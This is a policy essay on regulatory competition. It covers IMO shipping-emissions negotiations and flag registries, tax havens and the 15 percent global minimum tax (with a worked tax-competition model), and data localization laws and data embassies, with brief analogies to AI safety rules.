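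The IMO agreed in 2018 to at least halve shipping emissions by 2050, and in 2023 to reach net zero by about 2050. Pacific countries then campaigned for a levy of at least $150 on every tonne of emissions. More than 60 countries supported some kind of levy before the talks in April 2025, according to Gabbatiss, but large developing countries and oil exporters opposed it, so negotiators settled on the two-target compromise.

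Governments approved the compromise by 63 votes to 16. Liberia, Panama and the Bahamas voted for it. Pacific countries, which considered the compromise too weak, were prominent among the abstainers. The Marshall Islands probably abstained too, since it joined a closing statement by the disappointed Pacific group, which RNZ covered in *Pacific leaders disappointed at global shipping emissions deal* (2025). The Cook Islands Ministry of Foreign Affairs also says, in *Delay in IMO Net-Zero Framework adoption opens space for further discussion*, that the Cook Islands was one of only two small Pacific island states that approved the text.

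If the April vote had been the formal adoption vote, the framework would have passed easily. Even if Liberia, Panama and the Bahamas had switched to "no", the result would have been 60 to 19, or 76 percent in favor. To defeat it, opponents would have needed 11 of the 63 supporters to switch.

The United States had walked out of the April talks and threatened "reciprocal measures". The threats then grew, according to Beveridge & Diamond. Four US departments issued a joint statement in August, and just before the October adoption meeting the government listed port restrictions, port fees, visa restrictions and sanctions as possible penalties for supporters. Lloyd's List, in *The IMO and the law of the jungle*, describes threats against countries, companies and individuals.

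Delegates at the October meeting never voted on the framework. They were due to vote on the acceptance procedure, which the United States wanted to make explicit, and then on adoption. Singapore suggested postponing the decision, and Saudi Arabia then moved to adjourn for a year. The motion needed only a simple majority, and Energy Connects' *US Succeeds in Blocking Global Carbon Tax on Ships for Now* (2025) notes that more countries could vote on it than on adoption. It passed 57 to 49, with 21 abstentions and eight countries absent.

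Climate Home News (2025) reported that Liberia, Panama, the Bahamas and Saint Kitts and Nevis voted for the delay. So did China, India, Colombia and Kenya, which had also backed the framework in April. Opponents of the delay were mainly European and Pacific countries, so the Marshall Islands was probably among them, although Climate Home News does not name it.

### The counter-proposal and the second delay

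Liberia, Panama and Argentina proposed a rival plan in April 2026. It removed the fund and tied the targets to how much clean fuel was available, with a review every five years, according to The Maritime Executive's *Liberia Tables a Pragmatic Net Zero Proposal for the IMO* (2026). Saudi Arabia and other Gulf countries supported it. Without compulsory payments, there would be less money for the small island states that had asked for a levy.

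Five days before the proposal was reported, the Liberian, Panamanian and Marshall Islands registries issued a joint statement with shipping companies, shipowners' associations and two classification societies. The signatories asked governments to consider alternatives to the framework and said that support for the existing text was eroding. One of the companies was Bahri, Saudi Arabia's national shipping line.

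The framework remained the basis for further talks after that spring's meeting, but its supporters did not have the votes to adopt it. Observers quoted in Eco-Business' *Global green shipping deal still on course, say advocates* thought slightly more than half of the voting countries wanted it. American officials kept lobbying, and Marine Link's *FMC Chairman Laura DiBella Releases Statement on IMO Net Zero Framework* (2026) reported that the US delegation met more than 20 other delegations during the week.

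On 4 December 2026 the IMO postponed the decision again. According to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Defers Decarbonization Adoption With More Discussions Set for 2027* (2026), its members approved a three-page outline, not a legal text, and scheduled more talks for April and October 2027. The outline would start with a single emissions target and split it into two at some later date, but it does not set the numbers. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) found that ships would not have to comply before about 2030, two years later than planned.

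The EU's own rules on ship emissions remain in force. Herbert Engineering notes that the EU had offered to review them once the IMO adopted the framework, so shipowners who hoped to avoid a carbon price may instead face separate regional ones. The shipping industry's main associations had supported the framework largely to avoid separate regional prices.

### A government and the registry that sells its flag

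The Marshall Islands' diplomats wanted a higher carbon price than the framework offered, but the country's registry signed a statement that could lead to a lower price or none.

The registry has different interests. International Registries, Inc.'s *Marshall Islands Report* (2026) describes the company's business as supporting the country's maritime and corporate registries. Its filing under the US law on foreign agents, *Supplemental Statement* (2026), names the Republic of the Marshall Islands as its client. The filing mentions meetings, training and conferences on maritime matters, which is not evidence that the company lobbied against the framework. But the company's customers are shipowners, who would pay the charge, rather than the people whose islands are at risk.

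It is less obvious why a registry would oppose a charge that applied to every flag. Owners could not avoid it by reflagging, so no registry would lose business to another. The explanation may be that the charge would be enforced in ports. AFP, in a report carried by TerraDaily, noted that port inspections would make the framework hard to evade, even for the United States. A registry cannot shield its customers from a rule enforced this way once it is adopted, so it can protect them only by weakening the rule beforehand.

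It is unclear whether the registry's position has affected the government's. The Marshall Islands was not among the seven Pacific countries that S&P Global listed in April 2026 as supporting the framework as it stood or with minor changes. Absence from a press list is weak evidence, and Carbon Brief still counted small island states in general among the supporters that December. The joint statement asked governments only to consider alternatives, which a country could do without abandoning the framework.

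### How much the registries mattered

The registries' tonnage has played no direct part so far, because the framework has not reached the acceptance stage. In October 2025 Liberia, with 300 million gross tons, had one vote, the same as Tuvalu with its much smaller fleet.

The registry states' votes mattered more in the vote on the delay, but only slightly. If Liberia, Panama and the Bahamas had opposed the delay, it would still have passed by 54 to 52. If Saint Kitts and Nevis had also opposed it, the vote would have tied at 53–53 and the motion would have failed. Opposition from China, India, Colombia and Kenya instead would have had the same effect, so the four registry states were no more decisive than any other four countries that changed sides. Defeating the delay would not have guaranteed adoption, because Herbert Engineering judged that the opposition was already close to the one-third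 it needed to block it. If the observers in May 2026 were right, supporters were about 15 percentage points short, far more than the large registries could supply.

American pressure explains more of the change, though it is hard to say how much. In a statement carried by India Shipping News' *Adoption of the IMO NZF delayed*, UCL researchers took the shift in votes since April as evidence that the threats had worked. In the BBC's *Landmark deal to cut global shipping emissions in tatters after US pressure*, a delegate from the island states said the Trump administration had put heavy pressure on the Bahamas and on Antigua and Barbuda, which rely on American trade. Both sources supported the framework and had reason to blame threats for losing. Herbert Engineering reports that some delegations gave a different reason, saying they did not want to adopt an economic measure while the guidelines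 on fuels and incentives were unfinished.

Registry states were also unusually easy to threaten. The United States warned that it could make port calls expensive for ships from countries that supported the framework, and an open registry's business depends on those ships. Shipowners can leave Liberia's registry if its flag makes American port calls too expensive. Port states had already used this dependence on port access to push registries towards higher safety standards, but the United States used it to weaken their support for an environmental standard.

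But fear of the United States only partly explains what Liberia and Panama did next. They could have abstained, as Greece and Cyprus did in October, but instead they wrote a rival plan, which gave the oil producers a proposal from shipping countries to support. Even so, the oil producers shaped the December outline at least as much as Liberia and Panama did. The fund that Liberia and Panama wanted to remove is still under discussion. A new option, based on an idea from a group including Saudi Arabia and Iraq, would let companies that miss their targets invest in clean shipping projects and keep the returns.

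## Tax havens and the global minimum tax

A tax haven attracts foreign money with low taxes and often with secrecy. Like an open registry, it offers a legal home to businesses that do most of their work elsewhere. Port inspectors can turn away a bad ship because ships have to enter ports, but a company can book a profit in Bermuda without sending anything there. Other governments therefore needed a different way to counter havens, and they tried blacklists first. Since 2024, several dozen of them have applied a global minimum tax of 15 percent. If a haven taxes a company's profits at a lower rate, other countries can collect the difference.

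### Why small countries undercut

*Jeux Sans Frontieres* (Kanbur and Keen, 1993) uses a model of two neighbouring countries that differ only in population to explain why small countries set lower taxes than large ones. Everyone buys one unit of the same good, and each government taxes it to raise as much revenue as it can. People can buy the good at home, or travel to the border and pay the other country's tax. *International Commodity-Tax Competition and Asymmetric Producer Prices* (Yaşar, 2025) restates the model and its equations.

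Let t be the small country's tax and T the large country's. The small country's population is a fraction θ of the large country's, and δ is the cost of a shopping trip to the border from the far end of either country. When the small country's tax is lower, people in the large country cross the border if they save more than the trip costs, so a share (T − t)/δ of them shop abroad. Revenue per resident is then:

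small country: t × [1 + (T − t)/(δθ)]

large country: T × [1 − (T − t)/δ]

The smaller θ is, the more foreign shoppers the small country gains per resident for each dollar it takes off its tax. Each government raises its tax until the shoppers it loses cost it as much as the higher rate brings in. For the small country that means t = (δθ + T)/2, and for the large one T = (δ + t)/2. Both conditions hold at once only when:

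t = δ(1 + 2θ)/3 and T = δ(2 + θ)/3

Suppose δ is 30 and the large country has 1,000 people and the small one 100, so θ is 0.1. The small country charges 12 and the large one 21. The gap of 9 is worth the trip for 30 percent of the large country's people, so the small country sells to 300 foreigners as well as its own 100 residents. It collects 4,800, or 48 per resident. The large country collects 21 from each of the 700 people who stay, or 14.7 per resident. Two countries of equal size would each charge 30 and collect 30 per resident, and nobody would cross the border.

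The small country undercuts the large one because it loses little domestic revenue by doing so. Charging 12 instead of 21 costs it 900 in revenue from its own residents and brings in 3,600 from foreigners. The large country could keep all its shoppers by matching the tax of 12, but it would then collect 12,000, less than the 14,700 it collects when some of them shop in the small country.

Both taxes are proportional to the cost of travel, δ, so halving it would halve both. A company that trains AI models could move its registered office at little cost, but moving a data centre would be very expensive. The model therefore predicts much more undercutting when a rule depends on where the company is registered than when it depends on where its data centres are.

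### A floor that can help both countries

Suppose a treaty then forbids any tax below 18. The small country raises its tax to 18, and the large country, facing less competition, raises its own to 24. The gap shrinks from 9 to 6, so only 200 people cross the border, but each pays more tax. Revenue rises to 54 per head in the small country and 19.2 in the large one.

| Situation | Small country's tax | Large country's tax | Small country's revenue per head | Large country's revenue per head |
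|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal populations | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| One country a tenth the size | 12 | 21 | 48 | 14.7 |
| The same, with a floor of 18 | 18 | 24 | 54 | 19.2 |
| The same, with a floor of 24 | 24 | 27 | 48 | 24.3 |
| The same, with a floor of 27 | 27 | 28.5 | 40.5 | 27.1 |

A floor of 18 is the best one for the small country. At 24 its revenue is back to 48 per head, and above 24 it is worse off than with no floor at all, because the higher tax no longer makes up for the foreign customers it loses. (It would break even again only at a floor of 48, with both countries charging the same tax and nobody travelling.)

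A common tax rate would be much worse for the small country than a floor. If both countries had to charge exactly 18, the small country would collect 18 per head instead of 54, because foreigners would have no reason to come. Kanbur and Keen found that the small country loses from any common rate between the two original taxes, while both countries gain from any floor in that range. A rule-taking country could have similar reasons to accept a minimum standard but refuse to copy another country's rules in full.

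In *Pareto-Improving Minimum Corporate Taxation*, Hebous and Keen (2022) adapted the model to companies that move profits on paper. If both governments care only about revenue, the low-tax country does best with a floor at one and a half times its original rate and breaks even with a floor at twice its original rate. Ireland, with a corporate tax rate of 12.5 percent, would prefer a floor of 18.75 percent and would gain from any floor between 12.5 and 25 percent. The range is narrower if the high-tax government also values what its companies save by shifting profits, because it then raises its own tax less. In one such calculation, Ireland's preferred floor was 14.6 percent and its break-even point was 16.7 percent. The actual minimum of 15 percent lies between the two.

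These gains depend on the high-tax country raising its rate when the low-tax country does. In the revenue-only model, it raises its rate by half a point for each point the low-tax country adds. Studies that Hebous and Keen cite found that when other countries' average rate fell by one point, advanced countries cut theirs by 0.34 to 0.67 points. In a sample that included developing countries, the cut was 0.25 to 0.3 points. The gains also depend on both governments setting their rates at the same time. If either moves first, the low-tax country loses from a floor just above its own rate. For example, a high-tax country that moves first can cut its rate knowing that the floor stops the low-tax country from following.

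Many havens also started far below Ireland's rate. Under the revenue-only rule, a 15 percent floor would leave a haven that charged 5 percent worse off, because the floor is more than double its original rate. A country that charged nothing should gain from any floor that leaves some profit shifting in place, because it would then collect some revenue. *A Global Minimum Tax for Large Firms Only* (2024) fitted a different model to data and found that a minimum near 15 percent reduced havens' revenue and raised it elsewhere, with a net gain for the world. Theory alone therefore doesn't settle whether havens should welcome the tax.

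### Who becomes a haven, and how much profit moves

Dharmapala and Hines (2009), in *Which countries become tax havens?*, counted roughly 15 percent of countries as havens. Most were small, as the undercutting model predicts, and affluent. They were also unusually well governed, and this link remained strong after allowing for other differences between countries. A likely reason is that customers stay for a long time. Palau's flag is good enough for a ship's last voyage to the scrapyard, but a company that keeps its profits in a haven for years needs reliable courts and a government that won't change the terms.

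Havens can earn money from fees without taxing profits. *Market for Tax Havens* gives the example of a Cayman Islands trust, which costs $500 to register and another $500 a year. Fees from the offshore sector made up 33 percent of the islands' tax revenue in 2020.

Profit shifting means arranging a company's internal payments so that its profits appear in a low-tax country. A subsidiary in a haven might own the group's patents and charge the other subsidiaries for using them. The best-known estimate is from Tørsløv, Wier and Zucman's *The Missing Profits of Nations*, which compared profits with wages. Foreign-owned firms in havens reported far more profit per dollar of wages than local firms did, and the economists treated the excess as profit from elsewhere. They concluded that in 2015 multinationals shifted to havens 36 percent of the profits they made outside their home countries. Wier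 and Zucman later estimated that the share was about 37 percent in 2019 and that the shifting cost governments about a tenth of all corporate tax revenue.

One weakness of the method is that a subsidiary with expensive equipment and few staff looks very profitable relative to its wage bill even if no profit has been shifted to it. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes the minimum tax, argues in *Global Minimum Tax Shortfall Undercuts OECD's Own Selling Points* that the data behind early forecasts for the tax overstated profit shifting. In the newest figures, the OECD (2026), a group of mostly rich countries that organised the negotiations, expects the tax to reduce profit shifting by between 22.6 and 44.6 percent. If the 37 percent estimate is right and still roughly current, about 20 to 29 percent of multinationals' foreign profits would still go to havens.

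### Blacklists and information exchange

In 2000 the OECD named 35 jurisdictions as tax havens and threatened them with countermeasures. Two other international bodies, the Financial Action Task Force and the Financial Stability Forum, also published blacklists that year. The OECD's campaign at first covered low taxes as well as secrecy, but in 2001 the United States withdrew its support for pressing other countries on their tax rates. After that a haven could stay off the OECD's list of uncooperative havens by promising to be more open and to share information. Only seven jurisdictions were on the list in 2002, including Liberia and the Marshall Islands, and by 2009 it was empty, though havens had kept their low taxes. *Outlaw Heaven*, a conference paper on why states become havens, counts weak international punishment among the benefits of being one.

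During the financial crisis, the G20 threatened tax havens with sanctions, and the havens hurried to sign agreements to share information about account holders on request. A haven needed twelve agreements to satisfy the OECD, and some havens signed with one another. In *The End of Bank Secrecy?* (2014), Johannesen and Zucman tracked foreigners' bank deposits and found that most depositors did not react when their home country signed an agreement with their haven. A minority moved their money to havens without one, much as tanker owners under sanctions moved to smaller registries. The total held in havens barely changed.

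Information exchange worked better once it became automatic and covered nearly every financial centre. Since 2017, banks in a growing number of countries, now more than 100, have reported foreign customers' accounts every year without waiting for a request. The EU Tax Observatory, a research group in Paris, estimated in its *Global Tax Evasion Report 2024* that offshore tax evasion by individuals had fallen by about two thirds in under ten years.

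Automatic reporting can help tax offices find individuals' secret accounts, but it does little about a multinational that openly declares its profits in Bermuda. The tax office in the company's home country may know about those profits and still have no right to tax them, so a remedy had to change who could collect the tax.

### How the backstop works

The minimum tax requires multinational groups with annual revenue above €750 million to pay an effective rate of at least 15 percent in each country where they report profits. The effective rate is the tax a company pays as a share of its profit, and it can be much lower than the official rate.

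Suppose a German company books $100 million of profit in a haven where it pays tax at 5 percent and has no staff or buildings. The haven collects $5 million, which is $10 million less than the 15 percent minimum rate would bring in. Germany, where the parent company is based, collects the $10 million under the income inclusion rule. If Germany had not adopted that rule, other countries where the group operates could collect the money under the undertaxed profits rule and divide it according to how much business the group did in each.

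If the haven taxes the company at less than 15 percent, these two rules let other countries collect the difference. But the haven can collect it first through a domestic top-up tax that raises the company's rate to 15 percent. The company pays $15 million either way, so the haven's low rate saves it nothing. If the haven doesn't adopt the top-up tax, Germany can collect $10 million of that.

Tax havens did not have to agree to raise their own taxes for the global minimum tax to work. Hebous and Keen explain that the 2021 agreement behind the tax does not require a member to impose the minimum, only to accept that others may impose it on profits earned in its territory. A similar backstop for AI safety would be harder to design, because another government can collect a missing tax later but cannot run a missed pre-release test once a model is out.

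Havens can still offer some tax savings under the rules, which exempt a portion of profit that reflects real activity, measured by payroll and physical assets. If the German company had enough staff and buildings in the haven to exempt $20 million, the top-up would apply to the remaining $80 million and come to $8 million. Companies with revenue below the threshold can use havens as before.

### What the havens did

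Koch, Ostermann and Spengel (2026) surveyed 223 tax systems in *Impact of the Global Minimum Tax on Domestic Tax Legislation*. They classed a jurisdiction as a haven if it appeared on at least two of four published lists, which gave 22 havens, including China. By 2026, 14 of the 22 had a domestic top-up tax.

| Response by 2026 | Havens |
|---|---|
| Domestic top-up tax and both backstop rules | Five havens |
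| Domestic top-up tax and the income inclusion rule | Guernsey, Hong Kong, Isle of Man, Jersey, Singapore, Switzerland |
| Domestic top-up tax only | Bahamas, Mauritius, United Arab Emirates |
| No top-up tax, but a 15 percent tax on large groups | Bermuda |
| None of the three rules | British Virgin Islands, Cayman Islands, China, Costa Rica, Lebanon, Malta, Panama |

Bermuda had no corporate income tax until 2025. Its new 15 percent tax applies only to groups above the €750 million threshold, so it works much like a top-up tax. Guernsey, Jersey and the Isle of Man kept their ordinary rate at zero and added a top-up for large groups. They can collect tax from multinationals that would have to pay it somewhere anyway, while still charging other companies nothing.

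The backstop seems to be one reason for these choices. Koch and colleagues compared 104 countries and looked at what share of each country's ten largest sources of foreign investment had adopted the income inclusion rule. Where that share was 10 percentage points higher, a country was 7.7 points more likely to have a domestic top-up tax. This is consistent with havens adopting the tax to stop other treasuries from collecting it, but it is a correlation, and countries with many European investors may differ in other ways. The study found no similar correlation for the undertaxed profits rule.

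Speck (2026), in *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?*, quotes a *Financial Times* report that Guernsey, Jersey and Bermuda expected large windfalls from the minimum tax. ("Pillar 2" is the OECD's name for the tax.) Some had worried that multinationals would leave, but Guernsey's treasury lead, Charles Parkinson, said that fewer than 10 percent were doing so. Parkinson has an interest in saying that the tax works, and one tax specialist interviewed by the newspaper expected companies to wait longer before deciding. Even so, these early results look more like the model with a floor of 18 than with a floor of 27.

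Tax rates have also stopped falling. The average official rate in the 22 havens fell from 13.49 percent in 2015 to 13.27 percent in 2021, when governments agreed on the minimum tax, and then rose to 14.62 percent in 2025. The average among OECD countries also fell before 2021 and rose afterwards. Koch and colleagues warn that the pandemic left governments short of money at about the same time, so the minimum tax may not fully explain the change.

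Havens have found other ways to compete, especially refundable tax credits, which a government pays in cash if the company owes too little tax to use them. The minimum tax treats such a credit as extra income instead of a tax cut. Suppose a company earns $100 million, pays $15 million in tax and gets a $5 million credit. If the credit counted as a tax cut, the company's rate would be 10 percent and it would owe a $5 million top-up, which would wipe out the benefit. Because the credit counts as income, the rate is $15 million out of $105 million, or 14.3 percent, so the top-up is only $750,000 and the company keeps $4.25 million of the credit.

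Bermuda passed a law on such credits in 2025, including one aimed mainly at multinational insurers. Singapore, Ireland, Barbados and others have introduced or redesigned credits to qualify. Poorer countries may find it harder to offer similar credits. They have often relied on tax holidays, which need no cash up front but now tend to trigger a top-up tax. Countries therefore now compete through generous credits rather than low rates, which favours governments with money to spend.

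The tax nevertheless brought governments an extra €79 billion to €109 billion in its first year, according to OECD estimates in a wire report carried by WDEZ. That is 2.4 to 3.4 percent of the world's corporate tax receipts. The Cato Institute points out that the OECD had earlier forecast 6.5 to 8.1 percent, partly because it assumed that nearly every country would take part. The OECD now expects 3.2 to 5.4 percent a year once the full effects appear.

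### The exemption for American companies

The United States joined the 2021 agreement but never adopted the rules, and the Trump administration said they would make American companies less competitive. The country already had its own minimum tax on foreign profits, but that tax did not meet the OECD's conditions, as Fenwick's *What OECD's Pillar Two Side-by-Side Safe Harbor Means for US Multinationals* explains, so American groups would still have faced the backstop abroad. The G7 governments agreed in June 2025 to exclude them, and on 5 January 2026 the 147 members of the OECD's tax forum turned that deal into guidance. According to Mayer Brown's *OECD Pillar Two Side-by-Side System and New Safe Harbors* (2026), the official reason was that US law already taxed American companies' domestic and foreign profits robustly enough.

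For financial years starting on or after 1 January 2026, groups with an American parent can opt out of the income inclusion rule and the undertaxed profits rule. They still owe domestic top-up taxes, as EY (2026) notes. The answer to who collects the missing $10 million now depends on where the parent company is:

| Parent company's country | If the haven has a top-up tax | If the haven has none |
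|---|---|---|
| Germany | The haven | Germany |
| China | The haven | Other countries where the group operates, if they have adopted the backstop |
| United States | The haven | Nobody under the global rules, though US tax may recover some of it |

The US tax is a weaker substitute because it mainly averages a company's foreign profits across countries. An American company with $100 million of profit in a haven that taxes it at 5 percent and another $100 million in a country that taxes it at 25 percent pays an average of 15 percent, so a purely averaged minimum of 15 percent would require nothing more. The global rules apply the minimum to each country separately, so the company would owe another $10 million on its haven profits. Koch and colleagues also cite research finding that an earlier version of the US tax did not significantly reduce American companies' profit shifting.

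The exemption changes what a haven can gain by having no top-up tax. Suppose a haven with a 5 percent rate hosts one German and one American company, each with $100 million of profit there. With a top-up tax, it collects $15 million from each. Without one, it collects $5 million from each, and Germany takes the other $10 million from the German company. Dropping the tax would therefore cost the haven $20 million a year. Before 2026, it would have gained nothing in return, because other countries could have collected the other $10 million from the American company too. Now it could offer American companies a saving, and four new ones of the same size would make up the loss.

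A haven cannot easily keep its domestic top-up tax for German companies and waive it for American ones. City AM's *Global minimum tax holds despite Trump's exemption* reports that other countries recognise such a tax only if it does not discriminate in this way, and argues that the system has survived for that reason. It concedes that some havens could still abandon their top-up taxes. Havens whose customers are mostly American have the strongest incentive to do so.

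The clearest gap so far is in havens that never adopted the tax. The Cayman Islands, one of the ten largest destinations for American investment abroad, has neither a top-up tax nor a corporate income tax. Bermuda is also in the top ten, but its 15 percent tax covers American groups. Tencent and Alibaba, which both build AI models, are registered in the Cayman Islands, so a safety rule that followed a developer's place of registration would put them under Cayman law instead of Chinese law.

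The backstop therefore still applies to European companies that use havens, but the exemption largely removes it for American companies, for which the haven's own top-up tax is the main protection left. The OECD accounted for the exemption in its 2026 estimates and still expects effective tax rates in investment hubs, its term for low-tax financial centres, to rise by 5.5 to 6.9 percentage points. Those estimates depend on havens keeping their top-up taxes, which some now have more reason to drop.

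### The argument over tax competition

Kanbur and Keen's model includes only government revenue, so it counts any money shoppers save by crossing the border as a loss. In the example without a floor, the 300 people who cross save 2,700 in tax and spend half of it on travel, which is a real waste. They keep the other half, and whether that is bad depends on what the government would have done with the money. Kanbur and Keen acknowledged that the best response to freer trade across borders might be "to do absolutely nothing".

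Defenders of tax competition often doubt that governments spend extra revenue well. Yaşar traces the assumption that governments maximise revenue to a tradition in economics that sees them as "Leviathans". On that view, a neighbouring tax haven protects people from overtaxation. But if the revenue would have paid for schools or hospitals that people value more than the money, competition makes them worse off. The defence of competition is weaker for safety rules, because a developer saves money by skipping a test, while the people at risk may have had no dealings with the developer.

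The strongest objection to havens is that they gain much less than they cost others. The large country in the example would have collected 6,300 more if everyone had stayed home and paid its tax of 21, while the small country gained only 3,600 from the people who left. A government that loses revenue this way has to cut spending or raise taxes on people and businesses that can't move. Secrecy does further harm. *Market for Tax Havens* cites research on elites who use havens to capture public money, as well as reports that havens have been used to get around sanctions on Russia.

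The minimum tax's effect on investment is also disputed. Hebous and Keen left investment out of their model, but they acknowledge strong evidence that profit shifting can encourage real investment by making it cheaper. A company may build a factory it would otherwise have cancelled if it can move the profits to Bermuda and pay less tax on them. If so, high-tax countries could lose some jobs under the minimum tax even as they gain revenue. The OECD looked for this effect by comparing multinationals just above the €750 million threshold with those just below it, before and after the tax began. In the first year, the companies above the threshold paid higher effective rates, and the OECD found no statistically significant fall in their investment or employment. But companies plan factories years ahead, so any effect on investment may take longer to appear.

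## Data localization: rules copied from country to country

Open registries and tax havens attract foreign business by demanding little of it, but a country can also demand more than others do. Data localization laws, for example, require companies to store or process certain data inside the country. By 2023, governments from Sweden to Indonesia had about a hundred such rules. Many of the companies they cover are foreign and could leave, so these laws give some idea of how much a country can demand from companies based elsewhere.

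### What the laws require

*The nature, evolution and potential implications of data localisation measures* (Del Giovane, Ferencz and Lopez-Gonzalez, 2023), a study for the OECD, counts only explicit requirements to store or process data at home. It excludes privacy laws that make transfers abroad difficult, though these may also push companies towards local servers. The laws it counts vary a good deal in what data companies may store or process abroad.

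| Form | What the company must do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Local copy | Keep one copy in the country; others can be anywhere | British companies' accounting records |
| Conditional transfer | Store data locally and send it abroad only under set conditions | Australian health records |
| Local storage only | Keep the only lasting copy in the country, even if processing happens abroad | Indian payments data |
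| Local storage and processing | Do everything in the country, with no transfers unless an authority makes an exception | Data of Indonesian public bodies |

Keeping a copy of data in the country requires little more than disk space. Processing the data there is much more demanding because the company also has to run its software locally.

Some governments require access to data instead of local storage. Denmark's bookkeeping law required companies to store their accounts in Denmark until parliament dropped the requirement in 2015. A Danish company can now keep its accounts on a server in Ireland if the authorities can get them without difficulty. It must still keep any passwords and descriptions of its systems in Denmark, which is sensible, since a tax inspector can't read an encrypted file without the password.

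### How far the rules have spread

Del Giovane and colleagues found 96 data localization measures in force across 40 countries in early 2023, plus four in draft. Nearly half dated from after 2015. The figures are old, but the Digital Cooperation Organization (DCO, 2026), an intergovernmental body, relied on them in a March 2026 report.

More than two thirds of the measures took the strictest form, requiring local storage and banning transfers. Countries outside the OECD accounted for about 70 percent of all measures, and 91 percent of theirs took this form, compared with 35 percent of those in OECD countries. About a third of the measures applied to the whole economy, and 16 percent covered banking and payments.

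A rising count doesn't prove that governments copied one another. Companies everywhere were moving their records to foreign clouds in those years, so regulators in many countries faced the same problem. Some of the laws are also older than the cloud or apply an old rule about paper accounts to computers. It is easier to see what happened after a country adopted such a rule.

### India, Russia and Indonesia

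The Reserve Bank of India's *Storage of Payment System Data* (2018) gave payment companies six months to store all their payments data "in a system only in India". The central bank said it wanted "unfettered supervisory access" to the data because payments were growing quickly and some companies kept their data abroad. Companies also had to submit a board-approved audit by the end of 2018.

The Reserve Bank of India later published guidance that made the rule easier to comply with. Suppose a customer in Mumbai pays a shop in Pune at 10 a.m. on Monday, and the card network processes the payment in Singapore. The network may do this, but it must delete the data in Singapore by 10 a.m. on Tuesday and store it only in India. If the shop were in Paris, the network could also keep a copy abroad. The guidance also requires companies to get the central bank's approval before sharing the data with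 a foreign regulator, which gave India some control over what other supervisors see.

In 2021 India's central bank stopped American Express, Diners Club and Mastercard from taking on new customers in the country because they had still not met the storage rule. It had lifted all three bans by August 2022, after the companies complied. India had no authority over their head offices, but it could stop them from issuing new cards to Indians, and none of them wanted to lose that market.

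Russia had less success with foreign websites. A law in force since September 2015 requires companies to keep Russian citizens' personal data in databases in Russia, officially to protect the data. LinkedIn did not comply, and Russia blocked it in November 2016. Facebook and Twitter did not comply either, but they stayed online, and in 2020 a Moscow court fined each 4 million roubles, or about $63,000. That was probably far less than the cost of moving the data. Russia has since tightened the law, and since July 2025 companies may not use foreign databases when they collect the data.

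In 2012, Indonesia required operators of electronic systems for public services to have a data centre in the country, for the sake of law enforcement and sovereignty over citizens' data. Its replacement, Regulation 71 of 2019, requires public bodies and the operators they appoint to keep data in Indonesia unless the storage technology is unavailable there. Article 21 lets private operators store data abroad if the Indonesian authorities can still supervise them and get access. For most private companies, Indonesia therefore made much the same change as Denmark. Del Giovane and colleagues overstate the 2019 requirement by describing it as covering all data.

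### What a government gains from having the data at home

When a foreign company's servers are in the country, officials can act without its cooperation. Inspectors can visit the building, courts can give orders to the staff, and police can seize the machines. The government can also tax the building and equipment. A company that stores its data abroad might promise access and then refuse it. If it has no local property, the government can do little except fine it or block its service.

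Agreements between regulators can provide some of the same control as data localization. Brazil's central bank lets banks use foreign cloud services if it has an agreement to exchange information with the supervisor in the country where the servers are. A country that wanted to see a frontier developer's safety tests could seek a similar agreement with the regulator in the developer's home country, without asking the developer to move anything. It would then depend on that regulator having the tests and being willing to share them.

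Local storage also protects data from foreign governments less than its supporters often suggest. American law requires American cloud companies to hand over data under their control when they receive a valid order, even if the data is on a server in Mumbai. A country worried about American access would need to avoid American providers, which is much harder than choosing where those providers put their servers.

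Governments can also use this access for surveillance. Del Giovane and colleagues list review by national security services as one reason governments require localization, and warn that the stated reason may not be the real one. A foreign company can more easily refuse a request for a dissident's messages if it has no staff or servers in the country. But a government can watch people without a localization law. Mexico's telecommunications law requires phone companies to keep records of customers' communications for 12 months and give the authorities real-time access, but does not specify where the records must be kept. Whether a court must approve each request probably matters more to the people whose data is requested than where the server is.

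### What the laws cost

Businesses surveyed by the OECD and the World Trade Organization said localization raised their data management costs by 15 to 55 percent, depending on the type of measure. If data management made up 4 percent of a company's total costs, localization would raise that total by 0.6 to 2.2 percent.

These are companies' own estimates, and companies that dislike a rule have a reason to overstate its cost. The estimates also leave out any benefit to the public, such as when a supervisor prevents a bank failure because it can see the payments. The study reports that over 70 percent of respondents saw no link, or were unsure of one, between localization and aims such as privacy, security or innovation, but combining those two answers makes the result look stronger than it is.

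The study's interviews are more useful for explaining where the costs come from. Cloud companies keep prices low by concentrating their spending on a few very large sites, and a localization law forces them to build smaller ones or offer fewer services in that country. Small local businesses suffer most because they are the least able to pay for an alternative. Payment companies said fraud was harder to spot when they couldn't combine data from several countries, and cloud companies had the same difficulty with hacking attempts.

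Keeping all its data at home can also be dangerous for a country. Ukraine used to require government data to stay on its territory. Its parliament changed the law a week before Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, and officials then moved important registers to foreign clouds, out of reach of Russian missiles.

### Data embassies

A data embassy gives a government a more permanent version of that protection. It is a data centre in one country that remains under another country's legal control, as Reed Smith's *A new framework for data embassies* explains. Estonia set up the first one in Luxembourg under a 2017 agreement. It keeps copies of essential state registers there so the government could keep working if an attack destroyed the servers at home. Luxembourg's officials may not enter without Estonia's consent.

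The host therefore gives up the powers that a localization law is meant to secure. Luxembourg did this for another government's backups, and Bahrain extended the idea to ordinary business. Under Bahrain's 2018 cloud computing law, data that a foreign customer stores in a Bahraini data centre can remain subject to the law of the customer's country. Without this rule, a foreign bank might hesitate to put its records under the control of Bahrain's courts.

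Saudi Arabia proposed a broader scheme in a draft law published on 14 April 2025. Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025) describes the draft's three types of hub, including private data centres that host a foreign entity's data and services under foreign law. According to DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia introduces a draft Global AI Hub Law* (2025), only a "guest country" would operate the private hubs, and the law is meant to attract both foreign governments and companies that want to build AI infrastructure.

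The draft may also have been a way to get American chips. Analysts cited by Computer Weekly thought embassy status would let Saudi Arabia obtain AI chips that US export controls would otherwise have kept from it, because foreign operators would remain in charge of them. But in May 2025 the United States dropped the planned controls, and Nvidia announced a first shipment of 18,000 chips to a Saudi state fund before the law had passed. Saudi Arabia may therefore need the law less than it expected. The law was still a draft under review in June 2026, according to Across Africa News' *The Data Sovereignty Paradox* (2026).

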